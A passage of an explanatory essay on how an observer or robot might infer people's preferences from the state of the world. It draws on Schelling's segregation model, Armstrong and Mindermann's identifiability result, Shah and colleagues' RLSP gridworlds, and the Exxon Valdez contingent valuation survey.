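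Some critics think the model leaves out the actual history of segregation. Farrell (2008), in *Collective Action and Racial Segregation*, quotes a fellow blogger's objection that neighbourhood segregation "has historically been actively enforced and collectively sustained". *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of research notes, is harsher. It praises the model's beauty and its lesson about outcomes that nobody wants, but denies that the model has anything to do with the origins of American segregation. Davis and colleagues list collective action, government intervention and white flight among the causes, and note that housing discrimination has continued since the Fair Housing Act of 1968.

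Enforcement would explain why the separation was so severe without requiring most residents to want it. Either explanation makes it hard to infer residents' preferences from the map, which is largely a by-product of preferences about a few neighbours if Schelling is right, and mostly a result of what the people with the power to enforce segregation wanted if his critics are.

### Whose preferences does a map show?

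Bruch and Mare's *Segregation Processes* lists some of the people who affect where a household ends up: buyers, sellers, renters, landlords, agents, lenders and politicians. Their power is very unequal. Suppose a town's only bank refuses mortgages to black buyers in the eastern half, and all 300 black households live in the west. A robot that assumes one person arranged the town will infer that this person wanted segregation. If the robot instead assumes that each household chose its address freely, it will infer that the 300 black households wanted segregation, even though the bank made the decision.

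The two groups may also differ in how much they want like neighbours. In one of Schelling's experiments, stars demanded nearly twice as many like neighbours as zeros did. At the end, stars had 2.5 like neighbours for every unlike one, and zeros had 2.0. The difference was small because any star living next to a zero is also that zero's neighbour, so separating one group separates the other. Clark and Fossett describe a mathematical result by Junfu Zhang in which the city becomes segregated even though only white households have a racial preference. A map of that city would not show that black households had no preference.

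Other people's choices also limit where a family can live. Schelling observed that in almost any American metropolitan area it was easy to find neighbourhoods that were nearly all white or nearly all black, but hard to find one where neither group exceeded three-quarters. A mixed neighbourhood was unlikely to stay mixed long enough for a family to pay off its house. A family that wanted a stable, mixed neighbourhood would have had to settle for something else.

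Lindner and Shah want a robot to distinguish what a person could not control from what she deliberately designed. A family in a segregated city doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it chose its house but could not choose the city's pattern of segregation, which determined what choosing a house involved.

Constraints can look like preferences even in a survey. Clark and Fossett mention that people may want neighbours from their own group because they expect others to be unwelcoming or hostile. They point out that the reason doesn't affect the segregation a simulation produces, but it matters a lot for a robot designed to help people, because a family that is afraid of its neighbours might prefer a mixed street if the danger were gone.

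### When people make mistakes

People also act on beliefs, which may be wrong. Schelling describes Russell Woods, a neighbourhood of about 700 houses where a few black families bought homes in 1955. After the third sale, residents were convinced that the neighbourhood would become mixed. A year later there had been 40 such sales, and two years after that, most residents were black. A white family that left after the third sale may have done so because it expected a far higher percentage of black owners, so its departure doesn't show that it could not tolerate the 0.4% at the time. Such departures also help to make the expectation come true.

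To separate what people want from what they get wrong, an observer needs to know how they turn their wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this a *planner*. In their notation, a planner p turns a reward function R into a policy π:

p(R) = π

The observer sees only behaviour, so at best it learns π. It then has to work out both p and R, and many pairs give the same answer. A commuter who sits in the same traffic jam every morning could fit any of these:

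| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To spend little time in traffic | She takes the road she expects to be quicker, and misjudges it |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed list of what to do in each situation |
| To do exactly what she does | She always takes the action she likes best |
| To spend as long as possible in traffic | She chooses as if she wanted the opposite |

Watching her for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, and all four explanations still fit. For any reward function, some planner would lead to her behaviour. They add that an observer who knows nothing about the planner can't guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible loss.

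In cases like this, scientists often choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By this measure, the second and third explanations are among the simplest, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. The fourth is almost exactly as simple as the first, because it only adds two minus signs, one to what she wants and one to how she pursues it, and these cancel out.

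The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe people's biases precisely. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things. A full explanation would have to include, for instance, why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This part of the argument is a conjecture, and program length also depends on the programming language. But the problem of the minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, only on reversing a sign being easy, as it is in any ordinary programming language.

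Most people would dismiss the fourth explanation immediately, and they often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. A machine would need some of these assumptions too.

RLSP's Boltzmann-rational model is an assumption of this kind. It allows only for random mistakes, so it works badly for a commuter who makes the same mistake every day. Suppose the quicker road is worth 1 point more to her, but she takes the slower one for 20 mornings because she wrongly believes it is quicker. Under the model, someone who prefers the quicker road by 1 point takes the slower one 27% of the time, while someone with the opposite preference takes it 73% of the time. After 20 mornings, the likelihood ratio favours a preference for the slower road by about 485 million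 to 1.

The commuter also illustrates Shah's point that a machine needs a good model of people's mistakes to outperform them. A car that had learned the commuter's habits perfectly could drive her to work by the same road, and she would be just as late. To get her there sooner, it would need a model in which her choice of road was a mistake. Shah otherwise advised leaving things alone, which is sensible for vases but leaves traffic jams and segregated streets as they are. A machine following this advice should at least not act to preserve them, for example by discouraging a family from moving across a boundary.

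### Looking at each person's options

One reply is that the observer should ask what each person chose and what else that person could have chosen, rather than what the whole pattern would be good for. This applies the approach of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* to each household separately.

In all five moves on the ring road, a family left a place where it had fewer than two neighbours from its own group and stopped at the nearest place where it had two. No family that already had two moved to get three or four. An observer who saw these moves would correctly infer that families want at least two neighbours from their own group, and would have no reason to think that anybody wanted two solid blocks.

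What an observer can infer about a real household's preferences depends heavily on which homes were available. Suppose a family has an ideal share of neighbours from its own group, and loses 1 point for every 10 percentage points by which the actual share differs from it. The family chooses in the same slightly random way as Alice does in RLSP, and moves to a neighbourhood where the share is 95%. The observer wants to know whether the family's ideal is 95% or 60%.

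| Neighbourhoods available (share from own group) | Chance of choosing 95% if the ideal is 95% | Chance of choosing 95% if the ideal is 60% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or 5% | 0.9999 | 0.88 | 1.1 |
| 95%, 60% or 5% | 0.97 | 0.03 | 33 |

If there were only the two extremes, the move is almost no evidence that the family wants to live apart. If the family turned down a mixed neighbourhood, the same move is fairly strong evidence. A map of where everyone ended up doesn't show which of these happened, so the observer would need a good deal of extra data:

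| What the observer needs to know | Mistake it could otherwise make |
|---|---|
| Who moved, when and from where | Treating people who never moved as if they had chosen the pattern |
| Which homes were vacant and affordable at the time | Treating high prices or a shortage as a preference |
| Whom landlords, agents and lenders turned away | Attributing their decisions to the household |
| What the household expected each area to be like | Treating fear or a false belief as dislike |

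Sales records could supply some of this. Refusals are harder to find, since a family that expects one may never apply. Surveys can help with the rest. According to *Neighborhoods and Individual Preferences* (2024), Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare combined a simulation with survey data to decide which assumptions about people's preferences were most plausible. The Los Angeles survey let people imagine any mix they liked, whether or not such a street existed. But people may describe themselves as more tolerant in a survey than they are when buying a house.

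Looking at people's options doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem either, because the observer still has to assume that the family understood its options and chose sensibly among them.

Some preferences would not show up even in a complete record of options, because no household ever has the option of choosing the pattern. Schelling wrote that people acting individually can often affect only their own positions within the overall result. His example is people who would not donate money to the government but would vote for taxes that everybody has to pay. Similarly, all twelve families on the ring road might prefer alternating houses to two blocks, or they might not care. Their moves fit both possibilities, so the observer would have to ask them or see how they voted on a plan for the whole road.

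## Oxygen, quasars and a distant vase: preferences that leave no pattern

Like the families on the ring road, a person alone in a room can have preferences that her actions don't reveal. If she would have left the room in the same state whether or not she cared, the likelihood ratio is 1, and an observer can't learn whether she cared, however carefully it reconstructs the past. She may have had no occasion, need, power or time to act.

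### A vase that Alice never passes

Shah and colleagues built their fifth gridworld to show this weakness in RLSP, which infers a reward by working out how a person might have produced a single observed state. Alice starts in the bottom left corner and walks to a black door. The vase is far from her shortest route but on the robot's route to a purple door.

None of Alice's reasonable paths go through the vase, so she would take the same walk whether she cared about it or had never noticed it. RLSP therefore gives broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walks through the vase. With either the penalty on deviations or relative reachability, the robot keeps the vase intact, because neither method depends on what Alice did. This is the only one of the five worlds where RLSP does worse than relative reachability.

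When Shah and colleagues didn't tell the robot where Alice began, and treated every starting state as equally likely, the robot avoided the vase. If Alice had started at the purple door, her shortest path to the black door would have gone through the vase, so the intact vase is some evidence that she took care to avoid it.

Suppose Alice could have started from any of 20 squares and, if she were indifferent to the vase, would have broken it from four of them (the numbers are invented). An indifferent Alice would then leave the vase intact 80% of the time, and a careful Alice almost always. An intact vase is therefore weak evidence that she cares about it, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.25, but even a slight dislike of broken vases can be enough to justify a short detour.

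Shah and colleagues explain that a wider range of pasts keeps RLSP from "overfitting" to the few that fit a known starting point. This describes the algorithm correctly, but the better result was partly luck. The robot spared the vase because it considered walks that Alice never took. If the object had been a cardboard box that she didn't mind anyone stepping on, the same reasoning would have led the robot to protect the box. Being less certain about the past made the robot more careful with anything Alice might have damaged, which happened to be right in this case.

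It can also weaken good evidence. In the original vase room, RLSP inferred a smaller negative weight on broken vases when it didn't know the starting state, because Alice had no chance to break the vase in many of the possible walks.

A weight near zero can mean either that Alice doesn't care or that the robot has no evidence. RLSP produces a single set of weights, so it can't distinguish the two. The sampling version that Shah and colleagues set aside could, and they suggest that a robot could use it to avoid risks. Suppose the robot starts by assuming that the weight on broken vases is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the room adds no information. A robot that plans for the average treats breaking the vase as no loss. A robot that plans for a weight two standard deviations lower treats it as a loss of 2 points and goes around the vase. But the second robot would also be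 reluctant to damage anything else that Alice had never had occasion to damage, which would bring back some of the excessive caution that RLSP was meant to avoid.

A second vase would help more. RLSP uses one weight for all broken vases, wherever they stand, so if Alice had always walked around a vase in her hall, that evidence would apply to the distant vase too. Repetition therefore helps RLSP, even though it can learn from a single object. The evidence wouldn't extend to a telescope in the attic if nothing on Alice's usual route resembled it.

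### Oxygen and carbon dioxide

People need oxygen far more than they need vases, but it was plants and other organisms that put it in the air. Its share of the atmosphere would be about 21% with or without people, so what an observer finds matches the no-human baseline. Shah and colleagues point out that the atmosphere meets the human preference for oxygen in spite of human action, and that RLSP would not infer this preference. They think this hardly matters for household robots but may become important for more capable AI systems.

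The oxygen example leads to the opposite mistake from the anthill example. Plants maintain the oxygen in the air, so an observer who infers people's preferences only from what they maintain may wrongly conclude that people don't want oxygen.

Daniel Filan, also a doctoral student in Berkeley, raised a related point at the start of the project. People are well suited to their surroundings, and RLSP explains this by assuming that they changed the surroundings to suit themselves. But in the case of air, evolution fitted people to the atmosphere they already had.

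A naive observer might therefore conclude that people don't care what the air contains. It might also conclude that they want more carbon dioxide, because they have raised the concentration from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to more than 420, and have spent enormous effort extracting and burning the fuel responsible. By Shah's heuristic, this would be strong evidence of a preference.

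The carbon dioxide is a by-product of burning fuel for heat, light and transport. To recognise this, RLSP would need features for those three things. Even then, it might split the reward wrongly between them and the carbon dioxide, as it did between the running train and the missing battery. That mistake did no harm in the battery world, but a machine with a positive weight on carbon dioxide would be rewarded for burning coal even when nobody needed the heat.

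An observer could learn that people want oxygen by looking at places where they might run short of it. Divers carry tanks, airliners have masks above the seats and hospitals pipe oxygen to patients' beds. People who didn't care about oxygen wouldn't do these things, so they are evidence of a preference, like upright glasses on a ferry. But an observer who had seen only living rooms would find no such evidence, and the preference for a steady Sun leaves none anywhere, because nobody has ever had to arrange to do without one.

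### Quasars

A quasar is the extremely bright centre of a distant galaxy, where matter falls towards a giant black hole. Shah gives quasars as an example of things that people could not affect even if they wanted to. Quasars stay the same however people behave, so RLSP can't infer anything about what people would like to happen to them. People may not have strong preferences about quasars anyway, but Shah was not sure.

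People sometimes reveal a preference about something they can't control by adapting to it. Nobody can stop the rain, but roofs and umbrellas are good evidence that people dislike getting wet. Observatories are evidence that people are curious about quasars, but they don't show whether anyone would mind if a particular quasar disappeared.

This kind of missed preference matters most when a machine can do things that people never could. In 1900, almost nobody could have disturbed the deep seabed, so its condition was no evidence of whether people wanted it undisturbed. An observer who mistook their inability for indifference would see no objection to sending mining machines there once they existed.

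### Bob's messy room

Lindner and Shah use the example of Bob, who can tidy his room but is too busy, to show that the state of the world can't completely replace other ways of learning what people want. They still hope it can greatly reduce how much people have to explain.

Suppose tidying takes two hours. In an ordinary week, an hour of free time is worth 3 points to Bob, so if he leaves the mess, a tidy room is presumably worth less than 6 points to him. In the week before a deadline, an hour is worth 20 points, and the same mess shows only that a tidy room is worth less than 40. We can infer from the mess an upper limit on how much Bob values a tidy room, and that limit rises as he gets busier.

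A robot that can tidy while Bob works needs to know whether he would like a tidy room, not whether one is worth two hours of his own time. The mess is poor evidence of whether he would like one.

RLSP could explain Bob's messy room if its features included his work. In its model, Bob can't write during a step he spends picking up socks, so a strong wish to finish a report would help explain why he left them. But the reward function scores only states, not actions, so it can't directly represent that Bob finds tidying tiresome. If the features described only the room, RLSP would probably infer that he didn't mind the mess or even liked it.

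Seeing the room at other times would help. If Bob tidies whenever he has a free weekend, or hires a cleaner after a pay rise, the mess probably comes from a lack of time or money. If the room stays messy throughout a long holiday, he may not mind the mess.

### A canyon that people never visit

Economists ran into the same problem when they tried to put a value on nature. They usually infer what people value from what those people buy and do. If visitors spend $200 each to reach a canyon, the canyon is presumably worth at least that much to them. But somebody who lives far away and never intends to go may still be sorry if a dam floods it. Economists call the value that person places on the canyon *existence value*, a part of *passive use value*, which is the value of things people don't use directly. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) mention in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive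 Use* that economists like to say such value "leaves no behavioral trace".

John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, brought the idea into economics in his 1967 paper "Conservation Reconsidered". According to Resources' *Conservation Reconsidered Turns 50* (2017), most economists remember the paper for classifying the reasons people value the environment, such as simply enjoying the existence of a unique landscape.

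Conservation economists had traditionally worried about saving enough raw materials for future generations. Krutilla argued that technology was making this less urgent, because industry could find substitutes for scarce materials. But nobody can manufacture a substitute for a unique canyon, and flooding one is usually irreversible. If people prefer the canyon as it is, their preference belongs in economics as much as a demand for electricity does. In a magazine article of the same year, Krutilla added that preserving places of great beauty raises problems that neither markets nor governments are well equipped to handle.

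An invented example shows why a market could get the decision wrong. A dam would be worth $50 million. The canyon's 100,000 visitors would together pay $20 million to keep it, so an owner who could charge only visitors would build the dam. But if another 10 million households would each pay $5 to know that the canyon is still there, preserving it is worth $70 million. The owner can't collect the households' $50 million, because they can enjoy the canyon's existence without paying.

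Some of them may give to a conservation charity, which does leave a trace. But each gift makes almost no difference to the canyon, and a household benefits just as much if others give instead. Donations can therefore be far lower than what people would agree to pay if everyone else had to pay too, as with the taxes in Schelling's example.

### The *Exxon Valdez* survey

Since behaviour showed so little, economists asked people directly. In *contingent valuation*, a survey describes a specific change, such as protecting a stretch of coast, and asks people what they would pay for it. Their answers are "contingent" on the situation described. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* lists air quality at the Grand Canyon and the operation of the Glen Canyon dam among the subjects of such surveys.

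The best-known survey followed the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989, when the tanker struck a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. Resources' *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill* notes that many people who valued the Sound's wildlife and wilderness had never been there or never planned to go. Alaska was preparing to sue Exxon and wanted to know what the public had lost. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (1992) reported their findings to the state's Attorney General in *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values*.

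They spent 18 months developing the questions, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then visited a random sample of American homes and spoke to 1,043 people, a response rate of 75.2%. They spent almost half of each 40-minute interview explaining the spill and a plan to prevent another like it. Under the plan, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years, until all tankers had double hulls. Oil companies and households would each pay a one-time tax.

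Carson and colleagues tried to avoid inflating the answers. Interviewers showed no pictures of oiled birds and explained that the spill threatened no bird species with extinction. They also read out reasons to vote against the plan, such as that a household might need the money for other things. The researchers counted "not sure" answers as votes against.

Each person heard one of four prices and said how they would vote.

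| Cost to the household | Would vote for the plan |
|---|---|
| $10 | 67% |
| $30 | 52% |
| $60 | 51% |
| $120 | 34% |

It is easier to vote honestly on a plan with a fixed price than to say honestly the most one would pay for it. If the government can make everyone pay once the plan passes, people do best by voting yes if they think the plan is worth the price and no if they don't.

Interviewers then asked about a second price, higher after a yes and lower after a no. Someone who accepted $30 but refused $60 had a limit between the two. Carson and colleagues used these ranges to estimate what households would pay, then multiplied that amount by the number of English-speaking households, roughly 91 million.

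| Way of summarising the answers | Per household | National total |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $30 | $2.8 billion |
| Lowest average that fits the ranges | $53.60 | $4.87 billion |
| Average from a fitted curve | $79.20 | $7.19 billion |

The original report used the median and presented $2.8 billion as a lower bound. The averages are higher because a minority would pay much more than $30. The total varies by a factor of about 2.6 depending on which summary of the answers is used.

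In 1995, Jerry Hausman, Gregory Leonard and Daniel McFadden used behaviour alone to estimate the loss from missed recreation in the Sound at about $4 million, roughly 1/700 of the survey's lowest total. If the survey measured something real, an observer who looked only at visits could miss nearly all of it.

Exxon spent more than $2 billion on spill response and restoration, then settled with Alaska and the federal government for $1 billion. The Coast Guard introduced a scheme much like the one in the survey. An escort ship later pushed a tanker with steering trouble away from the rocks when the tanker was about 100 feet from them.

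### Do the answers express stable values?

Critics of contingent valuation, many of whose papers appeared in a conference volume sponsored by Exxon, doubted that people had such values before being asked. They thought an answer might instead express general support for the environment or the pleasant feeling of backing a good cause, which economists call a *warm glow*. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules for assessing oil-spill damage, appointed a panel to examine the dispute. The panel, led by the Nobel prize-winning economists Arrow and Solow, published its conclusions in the *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993).

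They found some of the criticism compelling. In one study, people would pay on average as much to save 2,000 migratory birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. In another, people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than those in one region. If the answers measured the value of birds or lakes, they should have risen noticeably with the number saved or cleaned up.

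A possible flaw in the bird study is that it described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", which may have sounded almost the same. Arrow and colleagues still thought the study raised serious questions. They also doubted that a household willing to pay $50, or even $5, to prevent one kind of damage would pay as much again for each of the many other kinds. Paying $30 for each of 100 programmes to prevent damage would cost a household $3,000.

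Carson and colleagues offer an innocent explanation for part of this. A household that has already paid for one programme has less money left, and may need the next one less if the two are similar, so its answer should depend on which programme it hears about first. This explains why people won't pay $30 a hundred times over, but it doesn't easily explain why people offered the same for 200,000 birds as for 2,000 when they had not yet paid for either.

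Comparing what people say they would pay with what they actually pay is a more direct check. In a Norwegian study, people said they would pay significantly more for membership of an environmental organisation than they actually paid. In a study of two Montana rivers, more people promised money than gave it when asked to pay immediately, but those who gave contributed about as much as the others had promised. Arrow and colleagues concluded that hypothetical questions tend to overstate what people will pay.

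They did not conclude that the surveys were worthless. They set out conditions for trusting one:

- It should use a random sample and, preferably, interviews in person.
- It should ask for a vote at a stated price, and allow people not to answer.
- Before the vote, it should remind people of similar places that remain undamaged and of other uses for their money.
- It should check that people understood and believed the description, and ask why they voted as they did.
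- Where the right choice is unclear, it should use the option that gives the lower value.

They would call a survey's results unreliable if many people refused to take part, or if the answers did not vary enough with the size of the damage. A survey that met the conditions could be "the starting point" for a court's assessment, and the court would also hear from expert witnesses and critics of the survey.

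Carson and colleagues say that their study already followed most of this advice. In its defence, they report that people who expected worse damage without the plan were willing to pay more, and people who doubted the ships would work were willing to pay less. This is weaker evidence than they would get from asking randomly chosen groups about spills of different sizes, since people who care more about the Sound may also expect worse damage. Arrow and colleagues thought the survey had not sufficiently tested whether people believed what it told them about the Sound's recovery.

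The University of Chicago's National Opinion Research Center gave the same questionnaire to a national sample two years later and got almost identical estimates. That suggests people weren't answering at random, but it doesn't show that they were valuing the Sound, because answers driven by a warm glow could be just as consistent.

Surveys can miss preferences too. About 18% of respondents volunteered that Exxon or the oil companies should pay for the whole plan. These respondents were willing to pay much less than otherwise similar people, though some probably cared about the Sound and objected only to paying for the plan themselves. When Carson and colleagues adjusted for this, median willingness to pay rose from $30 to $37.

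Arrow and colleagues suggested testing the method on real referenda, such as a local vote on raising property taxes to pay for a public project. Researchers would run a survey with the same price and compare its result with the actual vote. A ballot lets people act on preferences that their daily lives never reveal, but it shows only how many accept one price, since a voter who would pay $31 votes the same way as one who would pay $3,000.
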